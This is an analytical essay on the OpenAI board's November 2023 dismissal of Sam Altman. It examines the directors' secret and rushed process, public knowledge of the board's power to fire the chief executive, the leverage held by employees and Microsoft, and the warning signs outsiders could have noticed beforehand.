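Secrecy is a weak defence because the directors could have made several checks at little risk. Toner had asked for the Deployment Safety Board's paperwork before, so she could have asked about GPT-4 Turbo without raising much suspicion. That would not have revealed what Altman said to Murati, but it would have shown whether the model had been reviewed, which Sutskever wrongly thought he knew. Daniela Amodei no longer worked for Altman and had little reason to warn him. Calling an executive at Anthropic might have looked terrible later, especially for Toner, but the directors could have asked a lawyer to do it.

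The directors also chose not to warn Microsoft. It had no vote on the board, so they had no obvious obligation to consult it. Microsoft worked closely with Altman, and its leaders might have told him or pressed the board to stop. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and without telling it about the plan, the directors could not find out whether it would support a new chief executive.

They could not test the reaction inside the company either. Sutskever expected employees to have no strong feelings about Altman's removal. He might have learned how wrong he was from a few careful conversations with senior managers, but secrecy ruled those out.

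Altman was the person most obviously harmed. He had no chance to explain what he had said to Murati, or to say that Kwon had told him something different from what Kwon later told her. At the trial, according to Quartz (2026), he called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had offered little justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming. He had an interest in describing it that way, but nobody had shown him the case against him and asked for his answer, which even a chief executive who deserves to lose his job can usually expect.

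As a compromise, the same four votes could probably have put Altman on leave while an outside law firm interviewed the people named in the memo. The directors would have kept their plans secret until they acted, and could then have checked the evidence without worrying about who might tell him. Altman would presumably have fought a suspension too, and weeks of uncertainty could have damaged the company. But asking people to wait for an inquiry is easier to defend than a final decision that the directors could not fully explain. It is unclear whether they considered this option.

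### Whether the process was rushed

Sutskever said the process "was rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so he probably meant the short period in which the group turned its complaints into a written case and a decision.

Inexperience probably explains part of it. Directors who had been through such a dispute before might have insisted on interviews and a written account of their reasons, and would have known how badly a claim they had not fully checked could hurt them later. But Altman's attempt to replace Toner had also left the directors short of time, and an experienced board would have had the same deadline.

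Sutskever shares the responsibility for the weaknesses he described. He was a director as well as the main witness, he knew the company far better than the three outsiders did, and he could have asked Kwon a simple question. The outsiders could have spent an afternoon asking him, without alerting anyone, which claims he knew firsthand and which he had only heard from others.

### The evening before

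On 16 November the four directors met by video and voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. They told Murati that night because they wanted her to become interim chief executive. They were counting on her support but, according to Zvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, did not tell her why they were firing Altman.

The directors wanted to protect Murati as a source. As Zvi points out, this may explain why they kept their reasons from other people, but not why they kept them from Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence. She may not have needed to be told, since Sutskever testified that he had probably shown her the finished memo, though he could not definitely remember. Even if she had read it, she could not know which of her complaints had persuaded the directors or what they expected her to tell the staff in the morning.

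## What the public knew of the board's power to remove the chief executive

In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's board could fire him. When the directors did so in November, the news still astonished investors, reporters and Altman himself. Most of OpenAI's unusual structure was already public, but in documents that few people had any reason to read.

People could know that the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman without expecting the directors to use it. Just after the firing, Analytics India Magazine confused the two, writing on the basis of the June interview that Altman "knew that the board might fire him, well in advance". Altman knew the board had this power, as most chief executives do, but nothing suggests he expected the directors to use it.

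### What OpenAI had put on the record

| Document | Date | Who could read it | What it showed about the board's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bylaws | In force from January 2016, filed in August 2017 | Anyone who looked in California's register of charities | The board can remove any officer, with or without cause |
| OpenAI Charter | April 2018 | Anyone | OpenAI's main duty is to humanity |
| Announcement of the capped-profit company | 11 March 2019 | Anyone | The nonprofit's board controls the company |
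| Tax filings | Yearly, for 2016 to 2021 | Anyone who looked them up | The directors' names |
| "Our structure" web page | 2023 version | Anyone | The nonprofit controls the business, and its board decides when OpenAI has reached AGI |
| Investment agreements | Various, one from April 2023 | The people who signed them | The mission comes before profit |

The plainest statement of the board's power was in the bylaws OpenAI had filed in California, where people were least likely to see it. Under the bylaws, officers "serve at the pleasure of the Board", subject only to any rights they have under an employment contract. The president acts as chief executive and runs the business "subject to control of the Board".

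An outsider who read the whole filing could learn that the board had the power to fire the chief executive, but not exactly what procedure it would have to follow. According to the certificate of incorporation, the corporation has no members, which contradicts the bylaws, and the rules had presumably changed by the time the board outgrew its original limit of seven.

Boards choose and dismiss chief executives at almost every company, so anyone who knew only that OpenAI had a board could have guessed that it had this power. OpenAI was unusual in that no shareholders could replace the board if they disliked its decision. Fortune (2023) illustrates the point with a line from the OpenAI Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The Charter sets out principles for developing AGI and does not cover who appoints or dismisses the chief executive.

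In their 2019 announcement of the capped-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it "is controlled by OpenAI Nonprofit's board". OpenAI also reproduced one of the large purple boxes that opened its paperwork for investors and employees, along with a clause keeping the nonprofit in control. Four years later, the directors used this power against Brockman, and Sutskever voted with them.

Altman (2023) gave the fullest short description of OpenAI's structure up to that time in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He said that the nonprofit "fully controlled" the subsidiary, that a majority of the board was independent, and that the principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". He added that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern" and that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

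The "Our structure" page on OpenAI's website gave much of the same information, including the board's right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Readers would have had to infer that the same directors could dismiss Altman, but they could have done so easily.

The phrase "majority independent" became harder to interpret after Will Hurd's departure left the board evenly split between employees and non-employees. Altman had described independent directors in his testimony as people without equity, and he said he had none. If OpenAI counted him as independent, the board still had an independent majority, but outsiders could not tell from its description whether it counted him.

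### The warning to investors

The best-known text about OpenAI's structure is a notice in the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the subsidiary in which Microsoft invested. TechRepublic notes that it is part of the for-profit's own governing contract. The notice told investors that they could lose their money and that, because nobody could know what role money would play in a world with AGI, it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

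OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC*, dated 10 April 2023, is the contract for a vehicle that held investments in OpenAI. It opens with a similar notice, which warns that OpenAI may never make a profit and may put its cash back into research "without any obligation to the Members".

Both notices are about returns, and neither mentions the chief executive. But because the mission came first, directors could dismiss the chief executive if they thought the mission required it, even if investors lost a great deal of money.

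Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* points out that investors and employees with equity had to accept these terms. Signing a contract is weak evidence of having thought about it, and many employees probably paid more attention to the number of shares than to the purple box. But the professional investors had lawyers to read the contract, so they cannot easily claim they didn't know the terms.

### Whether the directors' names were public

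Soon after the dismissal, Forbes reported that OpenAI had named its directors on its website only since July 2023. Forbes relied on an archived copy of the site. Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* includes part of the article.

The claim is wrong as stated. The 2019 announcement named all eight directors at the time. Loeber, who also used archived pages, found that OpenAI's new homepage listed the directors that same day. In autumn 2021, OpenAI removed Holden Karnofsky from the list on its site and added Helen Toner.

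Forbes may have been describing a narrower change. OpenAI could have removed its list of directors after 2021 and restored it in July 2023, or started naming directors on a page that had not named them before. Either would explain what the reporters saw in the archive. Even by Forbes's account, the six names had been on the website for about four months when the board fired Altman.

Public information about who sat on the board was unreliable. On 11 March 2019, the announcement listed Shivon Zilis as a director, while OpenAI's new homepage omitted her and listed Sue Yoon, who had joined in 2018. The site still listed Yoon in November 2019.

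The tax filings were also slow to appear. On 18 November 2023, Loeber found none for 2022. The most recent covered 2021 and named ten directors, because Karnofsky and Toner had both served during that year. Four of the ten had since left. Someone relying on the filings alone would have thought Reid Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd might still be on the board to protect Altman.

Loeber describes people on Twitter asking, after the firing, who was on the board, and then "who on earth are Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner?" They evidently had not been following OpenAI's governance, but they may still have known that a board could fire a chief executive, since their questions were about who the members were.

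### What Altman said about it

When Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, he used the first part of his speech to explain OpenAI's structure, products and safety work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023). He also told the senators that he held no equity in the company.

Altman's most direct remark came on 22 June, at a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco. The interviewer, Emily Chang, said he had an incredible amount of power and asked why people should trust him. "You shouldn't," he replied. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* gives more of the answer. He said he had no "super voting shares", which let some technology founders outvote everyone else, and continued, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." He added that the board should, over time, become democratic enough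 to include all of humanity.

Altman presented the board's power to remove him as a reassurance that people did not have to rely on his good character. That reassurance held only if the directors could actually use the power.

The answer was accurate but incomplete. Shares at OpenAI carried no vote on the nonprofit board, so nobody had super voting shares, and Altman would have gained no formal control by owning equity. He was protected because he was one of the directors who would have to decide whether to fire him, and because his closest colleague chaired the board. Neither fact appeared in the answer, at least in the version Fast Company Middle East printed.

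When Altman reassured the public that the board could fire him, he may never have expected it to do so, but it is a little unfair to criticize him for that. Almost any chief executive who says the board can fire him expects to keep his job, and Altman had accepted an arrangement in which he could not outvote the directors with shares.

He stood by the remark afterwards. Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*, reports that when the subject came up at Davos two months after the firing, Altman said, "The board did that." He said he had been "super confused" and "super caught off-guard", "but this is the structure". He also said that the board had "all of the power" at that moment, and that he had immediately begun thinking about what to do next. He therefore does not seem to have doubted at first that the dismissal was valid.

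### How the press described the power

Reporters had explained the nonprofit's control of the capped-profit company since the company began. In March 2019 VentureBeat wrote that the nonprofit's board would own and control the new business. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) reported this sarcastically, adding "never fear, its intentions are pure". The article expressed doubt about a charity turning itself into something that could pay investors, despite the plan for the nonprofit board to govern the new company.

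By the summer of 2023 Altman was famous, and the articles were mostly about him. Shin (2023) began *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now* by saying that Altman wanted to "maintain control of OpenAI" and that a stock market listing would limit his freedom to make decisions. Altman had actually said that "we" might make decisions about superintelligence that investors would find very strange. The nonprofit board, where he had one vote, legally had the final say over such decisions.

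Coverage of the Bloomberg interview had a similar emphasis. Robison (2023) opened with Altman's lack of equity and his comment that he already had "enough money". Fast Company Middle East did print the remark about the board, but as the last of seven notable quotations, and introduced him as perhaps "among the most powerful people in the world". Neither publication had any obvious reason to dwell on the remark, since it is hardly news when a chief executive acknowledges that his board can dismiss him.

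These few articles cannot represent everything written about OpenAI before the firing, but they suggest that the press knew the board had this power and treated it as background. In *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, Mathews (2023) mentions that she had reported on the structure earlier in the year and explained that it was meant to limit any one company's control over AGI. At least one business reporter had therefore taken the structure seriously while Altman's position still looked secure.

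Even careful reporters could get the details wrong. Mathews wrote that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI, but the rule announced in 2019 allowed a minority of directors to hold one. Readers who wanted to know exactly how the board worked would have needed the original documents.

### What investors and Microsoft expected

The venture capital firms had invested in OpenAI but had no seats on its board. Mathews reports that Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, a16z and Sequoia had bought their shares through tender offers, in which investors buy shares from existing holders such as employees. Tender offers cannot account for all of Khosla's investment, because OpenAI named the firm as an investor in the first announcement in 2019. One investor told Mathews anonymously that nobody had informed them of the plan to remove Altman.

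Mathews had also seen investment materials from earlier in 2023 and found nothing in them equivalent to a "Key Man" clause, which gives investors rights such as withholding further money if a named person leaves. Investors often ask for one when they think a business depends on its founder.

The missing clause shows that investors had no contractual protection against Altman's departure, but it is weak evidence of whether they had considered the possibility. They may have left it out because they did not expect him to go. However, OpenAI was in such demand that it could probably have refused such a clause, and a buyer in a tender offer has little left to withhold after paying.

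Share prices also can't show whether investors considered the board's power, because an investor who had thought carefully about the board might have paid almost the same price as one who had never heard of it. If an investor put the chance of a sudden dismissal at one in fifty and expected it to halve the company's value, the expected loss would be 1 per cent. Those figures are invented, but nobody could detect a discount of that size in a company that Robison valued at $27 billion in June and that was reportedly worth $80 billion by November.

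An AI-focused venture capitalist told Forbes after the dismissal that the directors were not the business leaders "you would want governing the most important private company in the world". Anyone could have made the same criticism in July, when the website listed the six directors, and this investor may have done so privately. Complaints that surface only after a board has done something unwelcome are poor evidence of what anyone thought beforehand.

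On 10 November 2023, a week before the firing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the audience at a conference in Paris whether they would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being", according to The Economist. He was praising OpenAI and criticising Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's shares give him control.

Smith knew about the structure and thought it attractive enough to use as a selling point. His comparison with Meta depends on the board's power being real, because OpenAI would be in much the same position if nobody could overrule or dismiss Altman. But he was promoting a partner's technology, and the remark doesn't show that he had imagined the directors using their power, as they did a week later.

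In January 2023, Smith sent Microsoft's board an internal memo that, according to GeekWire, projected a return of $92 billion on a total of $13 billion invested, about seven times the investment. Musk's lawyer questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the memo at the 2026 trial. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* reports that Nadella had seen the partnership as clearly commercial from the start.

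Nadella testified that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least" by Altman's dismissal. He thought a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He was objecting to how the directors behaved, which is compatible with knowing that they were entitled to act without him.

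In its first public statement, Microsoft treated the board's decision as final. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, quotes the company as saying it "remains committed to Mira and their team", meaning Mira Murati, the new interim chief executive. Microsoft did not suggest that the board had exceeded its authority, though it may only have been trying to reassure its customers.

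### Hidden, or public and discounted

The people who knew OpenAI's governance structure best were among those most surprised by the firing. Altman had explained the structure to the Senate, Brockman had announced it publicly, and Microsoft had negotiated several large agreements around it. They knew the board could remove the chief executive but had misjudged how willing the directors were to use that power.

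ChatGPT users who had never thought about who ran OpenAI were unlikely to know that the board could remove the chief executive, even though the relevant facts were public. The bylaws were in a state register, the latest tax filing described an earlier board, and the articles these users were likely to see concentrated on Altman. Most of them could have had the impression that he was in sole charge.

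OpenAI could easily have been clearer by publishing one page with its current bylaws, the directors' names and the number of votes needed to remove the chief executive. That page would have answered nearly every question people asked on 18 November. OpenAI was under no obvious pressure to publish it, since hardly anyone was asking before then.

But the firing would probably have been almost as surprising with more openness of this kind. The most important facts the public lacked were that Sutskever had turned against Altman and that three other directors no longer believed what Altman told them. Bylaws and tax filings could not have revealed this, and even Altman, who sat on the same board, did not know it.

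People looking at the public evidence in October 2023 also had sensible reasons to think that Altman had a very small chance of losing his job within a month. OpenAI was growing extremely fast, half of its directors were its own executives, and boards seldom dismiss a founder at the height of his success.

Investors, Microsoft and the business press probably knew that the board could remove the chief executive but gave that power little weight. The general public had mostly never heard of the board. One group went further and assumed that the directors could not make a dismissal last, whatever the documents allowed. They were proved right when Sam Altman returned as chief executive five days after the board fired him.

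### Why the legal power did not settle the matter

The directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive. But OpenAI needed several hundred skilled employees, research funding and computing power to pursue its mission, and the board could not force people to keep working there or to keep providing the money and computing power.

Employees were free to resign, but Altman said at Davos that carrying out their threat to leave "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many of them was most of their wealth. He took their willingness to risk it as a sign of commitment to the mission.

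That is partly true, but the risk was smaller than he made it sound. Pringle reports that Microsoft had offered to match the pay of anyone who followed Altman there. The threat was also likely to work because carrying it out would have been so destructive, and if it worked, nobody would lose anything. Employees could have signed the letter whether they cared only about their shares or only about the mission.

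The board also did not control OpenAI's computing capacity. Mathews quotes her Fortune colleague Jeremy Kahn, who wrote that OpenAI was "entirely dependent" on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models. He argued that by relying on one company for most of its money and computing, OpenAI was "essentially handing control to Microsoft", even though no formal rule gave Microsoft that control.

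Microsoft also held copies of OpenAI's most powerful models, its most valuable product. In his Senate testimony, Altman assured senators that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. He also mentioned, in a passage on cybersecurity, that OpenAI did not share the weights of those models outside the company and "our technology partner Microsoft". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model.

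Soon after the firing, Nadella said in a podcast interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". When Musk's lawyer suggested at the trial that this was a claim to control OpenAI, Nadella said he had been talking about the technology. He said Microsoft had "agency" and would still have had a stake in the AI under development if OpenAI had collapsed.

His explanation is plausible, since customers were worried about losing a service they depended on. It also explains well why the board was in a weak position. An ordinary supplier would suffer if its main customer fell apart, but Microsoft could hire the staff and already had the models and the machines to run them.

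The third constraint was the need for money. Investors had no votes, but OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would need billions of dollars in the coming years, and it could not force anybody to provide them. The Economist reports that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap on investors' returns would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a sign that investors could bargain for better terms. If those increases compound, the cap doubles in about four years. If investors can get the cap raised in this way, it restrains them less than it first appears to.

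Some of these weaknesses were visible in advance. GeekWire (2023) reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI came up at the Senate hearing in May, six months before the dismissal. By then, an attentive reader could have concluded both that the board had the right to fire Altman and that it might have trouble coping with the consequences. These points were easy to miss when OpenAI described the structure as a guarantee of independence.

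No outside group could have reversed the decision alone. Staff who resigned would have needed a new workplace with enough computers to continue their work. Microsoft had the computers, but without the researchers its models would soon have gone out of date. Together they were powerful because each could supply what the other lacked, and Altman was willing to join either a restored OpenAI or a new laboratory at Microsoft.

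Public Citizen, an American consumer group, went further in a letter about OpenAI's charitable status, asking California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit was now under the "effective control" of the business it was supposed to govern. While the directors were still deciding what to do, Kahn wrote that if they asked Altman back and resigned, it would prove that the structure had failed.

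A board that cannot keep its choice of chief executive for a week has less control than its documents suggest. Microsoft's influence also seems to have continued afterwards, since the jury saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible new directors. But the board's legal power affected the outcome. Neither the staff nor Microsoft could vote a director out, so they had to persuade the people who had fired Altman to agree to his return. He came back without a seat on the nonprofit board and regained one only in March 2024.

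## Warning signs outsiders could have seen

In hindsight, OpenAI had shown several warning signs before it fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Senior researchers had left to start a rival, three directors had left the board without being replaced, and another director had published a paper that praised the rival. But much of the most striking evidence about Altman became public only after the firing.

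### Who could see what

| Who could see it beforehand | Sign | When it happened | When it became public | What it could have told an observer then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Researchers leave and found Anthropic | December 2020 to 2021 | At the time | Some senior people wanted a different kind of company |
| Anyone | Three directors leave and nobody replaces them | January to July 2023 | March to July 2023 | Fewer people would decide any dispute |
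| Anyone | The FTC investigates OpenAI | By July 2023 | July 2023 | OpenAI had legal trouble, like many technology companies |
| Anyone | Toner's paper | October 2023 | At the time | One director would criticise the company in print |
| Former colleagues | Senior staff at Loopt, Altman's first company, ask its board to dismiss him | Before 2012 | Hinted at in 2014, clear in December 2023 | Some people who had worked for him objected to how he managed |
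| Former colleagues | The leaders of Y Combinator ask him to go | 2019 | 22 November 2023 | They thought he was neglecting his job |
| OpenAI staff | Altman writes to staff about the company's "tribes" | 2019 | November 2023 | OpenAI had factions, and he knew it |
| Some OpenAI executives | Altman gives colleagues contradictory messages | 2022 and 2023 | December 2023 onwards | He was hard to work for, and perhaps dishonest |
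| Directors | Labenz's warning about GPT-4 | Late 2022 | November 2023 | The board had little first-hand knowledge of the model |
| Directors | A wrong assurance about GPT-4 safety approvals | Winter 2022 | In detail, 2025 | They needed to check what Altman told them |
| Directors | Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund | Discovered in summer 2023 | February 2024 | He had not told them about a possible conflict |
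| Directors | Altman's calls about McCauley's opinion of Toner | October 2023 | December 2023 | He might be misreporting what colleagues thought |

An attentive outsider could have known that OpenAI had disagreements about safety and a small, evenly divided board. None of the public signs concerned Altman's honesty, which was the reason the directors gave for dismissing him. Former colleagues, a few executives and the directors had the evidence about his candour.

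Current and former employees had reasons to keep quiet. A person familiar with the directors' thinking told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that employees approached board members warily because they feared what would happen if Altman found out. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork also allowed the company to cancel the equity of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

On 20 November 2023, Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had worked for Altman for two years before moving to Google DeepMind, wrote on X that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions and had treated others worse. An OpenAI employee, Chelsea Voss, described its leaders more favourably in a post titled "I Feel Safe Expressing Myself to Leadership", which is included in Gwern's reading list on Altman. Both posts appeared after the firing, when people were taking sides.

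### The departures that led to Anthropic

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. According to the announcement (OpenAI, 2020), he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Altman thanked him and said he looked forward to working with the new group. Amodei had thanked Altman at a staff meeting and said they shared the goal of safe AGI.

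A careful reader could have guessed that the disagreement was about products, because OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year, a service that let other companies use its models. The departure announcement also put Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships. In it, Altman said that the company's focus on safety had "never been stronger", which might have made a suspicious reader wonder whether safety was in dispute.

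Over the following weeks, people tracking the story on Twitter and LinkedIn counted about ten departures, more than "a handful." They included Daniela Amodei, who had run safety and policy; Jack Clark, the policy director; and Tom Brown, a leading author of the GPT-3 paper. Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, left in January 2021 but did not join Anthropic.

One online commenter wrote at the time that the exits made OpenAI look worse on AI risk. Another pointed out that Jan Leike had just joined to lead its alignment work. They were arguing about whether OpenAI would take safety seriously enough, and nobody in the discussion suggested that the people who left distrusted Altman personally.

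That explanation took years to come out. The Amodeis' complaints about Altman's tactics, which Nolan summarises, appeared in Karen Hao's book only in 2025. In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation revealed that Dario Amodei, like Sutskever, had compiled memos about alleged deceptions, according to Semafor's summary, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

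Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, was still on OpenAI's board when she left the company, so, unlike the public, he could easily have heard why. There is no evidence that he passed anything on to the colleagues who later dismissed Altman.

About ten researchers, including the people in charge of research, safety and policy, left OpenAI for the same new rival within a few months. Researchers often leave technology companies to start their own, but it is much less common for this many to leave together, and the departures were a sign of serious disagreement. They happened nearly three years before November 2023, however, so an outsider could reasonably have thought that the people who disagreed with Altman had already gone.

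### Y Combinator and Loopt

Altman ran Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. Four days after OpenAI fired him, a profile in Fortune (2023) still gave the accepted account that he had left Y Combinator "amid a staff shakeup" to run OpenAI full-time.

The next day The Washington Post published a different account, which Gulf News carried as *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*. Three people familiar with the matter said that Paul Graham, Altman's mentor, had flown from Britain to San Francisco to remove him from Y Combinator, the startup incubator. Former associates complained that Altman put his own priorities, above all OpenAI, ahead of his duties and was often absent. They also complained about a fund he had created with his brother Jack, which invested in startups he found through the incubator. Others there made similar investments, and Y Combinator later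 limited the practice.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2023 that Altman had proposed becoming Y Combinator's chairman and announced this on the firm's website before the partners had agreed, and that the firm later removed the announcement. Graham told the newspaper that if anyone had fired Altman, it was Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and co-founder, but that "fired" was the wrong word because Altman had agreed immediately. In 2024, Graham described Altman's departure as a choice between two jobs.

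In both versions, Y Combinator's leaders would no longer let Altman run both organisations. That could have been simply because OpenAI needed a full-time chief executive. The disputed announcement is more troubling because it resembles the later complaint that he told people things were settled when they weren't.

Anyone comparing old copies of the website could have noticed that the announcement had changed, but hardly anyone had a reason to look. Even Peter Thiel, who had backed Altman's investments, reportedly did not know for years how the job had ended.

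Altman started Loopt, a location-sharing service, in 2005 while he was a student at Stanford. According to the Journal's December article, senior employees twice asked its board to dismiss him, complaining of chaos and of the time he spent on side projects. The board kept him, though some later summaries wrongly say that Loopt fired him. Another company bought Loopt in 2012. A Vox article had hinted at the episode in 2014, when Altman took over Y Combinator, but too vaguely for readers to make much of it.

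The Journal reported in a subtitle, which Gwern lists, that Altman had lost the confidence of top leaders in all three organisations he had directed. If a reporter had published that history in 2022, it would have been the most useful public warning, because it concerned Altman himself and included similar complaints from people with no connection to AI safety.

Even so, this history is weaker evidence than it may seem. Reporters went looking for old grievances because OpenAI's board had just fired Altman, and they could probably find some in the past of most famous founders. Altman's supporters could also point out that Graham had funded Loopt and still chose Altman to lead Y Combinator. The investor Keith Rabois told the Post that people found Altman polarising because he was "young, successful and ambitious", and they were envious. Rabois is no more neutral than the critics, since he is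 a friend of Altman's and Altman officiated at his wedding.

### Signs that pointed the other way

To outsiders, OpenAI appeared to be doing very well in autumn 2023. On 6 November Altman presented new products at the company's first developer conference, where Gulf News says he came across as "a millennial Steve Jobs". OpenAI was offering Google researchers pay packages of up to $10 million to join, and Altman told the press that he hoped to raise more money from Microsoft.

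Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares while OpenAI's board was discussing the removal of its chief executive. The deal valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier in the year.

Altman seemed untroubled in the days before his firing. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman was raising a VC fund when OpenAI fired him* (2023), he was in good spirits that week and went to an industry gathering on Wednesday evening, two days before the announcement. On Thursday, the day the directors voted, he spoke at an international summit in San Francisco.

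These signs accurately reflected demand for OpenAI's products and shares, but the directors were worried about Altman's candour. A buyer's lawyers would check the accounts and contracts, but would be unlikely to learn what Altman had said to another director on the phone. The conference audience could not see that one of the products, GPT-4 Turbo, was at the centre of Murati's complaint about the safety review.

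Some warning signs became public only when Altman was fired or in the days after. Microsoft's $10 billion investment had been in the news for months, but two days after the firing Semafor reported that OpenAI had so far received only a fraction of it, and that much of the investment was in cloud computing, not cash. Altman was also raising a venture fund and pursuing his chip project while running OpenAI. Former colleagues at Y Combinator might have recognised the habit of taking on outside projects, but the public learned about the fund on the day of the firing and about complaints at Y Combinator five days later.

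The visible hostility to Altman that autumn came from outside the board. The Post reported that a growing number of AI executives and investors were alarmed by his talks with regulators because they thought he was encouraging rules that would hold back smaller, open-source competitors. An outsider looking for Altman's opponents would have found these critics, who thought he worried too much about AI in public, and could easily have missed the directors' concern that he was too hard to supervise.

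### Testing for hindsight

Many companies lose directors, leave board seats empty and have disputes among their leaders, but very few of them fire a successful chief executive. A warning sign is therefore more informative the more often it appears at companies about to fire one than at other companies.

Outsiders could have inferred little from the public signs, even on made-up but generous numbers. Suppose that one booming startup in 1,000 dismisses its famous chief executive in a given month, and that each of three signs (the exodus to Anthropic, the empty board seats and a director's critical paper) is five times as common at companies about to do this as at other companies. One sign would raise the chance from 0.1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. All three would raise it to about 11 per cent if they were independent, but they came partly from the same old argument about safety, so the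 real figure should be a good deal lower. A careful outsider would have been right to worry more than usual about OpenAI while still considering a dismissal very unlikely.

The FTC investigation was not unusual, and each of the three directors had an ordinary reason to resign. It was more unusual for a company in such demand to lose a third of its board in about six months and appoint nobody, which Loeber found "a little odd" when he put the dates together. Sitting directors also rarely publish comparisons that favour a competitor, though few people outside AI policy would have read Toner's paper before the firing.

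Executives held half the board's seats and there were no shareholders to appeal to, so any serious disagreement could come down to a single vote. At least one outside director had also published doubts about the effects of OpenAI's products. From these facts together, though not from any one alone, an outsider could fairly have concluded in late October that the board was fragile. But that outsider might just as easily have predicted that Altman would push Toner out, which he was trying to do.

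The directors had much better evidence than outsiders and still took a long time to interpret it. In the podcast interview that Fortune reported, Toner called Altman's attempt to push her off the board "another example" of behaviour that damaged the directors' trust. The attempt persuaded her partly because of earlier examples, nearly all of which were unknown outside the company.

No one appears to be on record before 17 November as predicting that OpenAI's board would turn on its chief executive. Gwern's list includes more than a dozen news articles about OpenAI from earlier in 2023, and none of their titles mentions the empty board seats or a quarrel among the directors. One of the articles may still contain a warning that its title doesn't mention. But Gwern took a close interest in the firing and would have had good reason to include a prediction that came true.

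The closest thing to a warning sign among the listed sources is an article in which the investor Vinod Khosla defended OpenAI's complex structure, presumably because someone had questioned it. It apparently appeared not long before the dismissal. Within days of the firing, Khosla published another article, which argued that the board had set back the promise of AI.

Early critics of OpenAI's structure, such as Nonprofit Quarterly, mostly doubted that a charity could safely take on investors. Readers who shared that doubt would have expected the board to be too obedient, so the dismissal would have surprised them.

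The clearest claim that people could have foreseen the firing came a day after it, when Loeber called the outcome "almost predictable". He based this on the board's smaller size and its members' conflicts of interest, neither of which had changed since mid-July. Nobody is known to have publicly drawn that conclusion in the four months before the firing.
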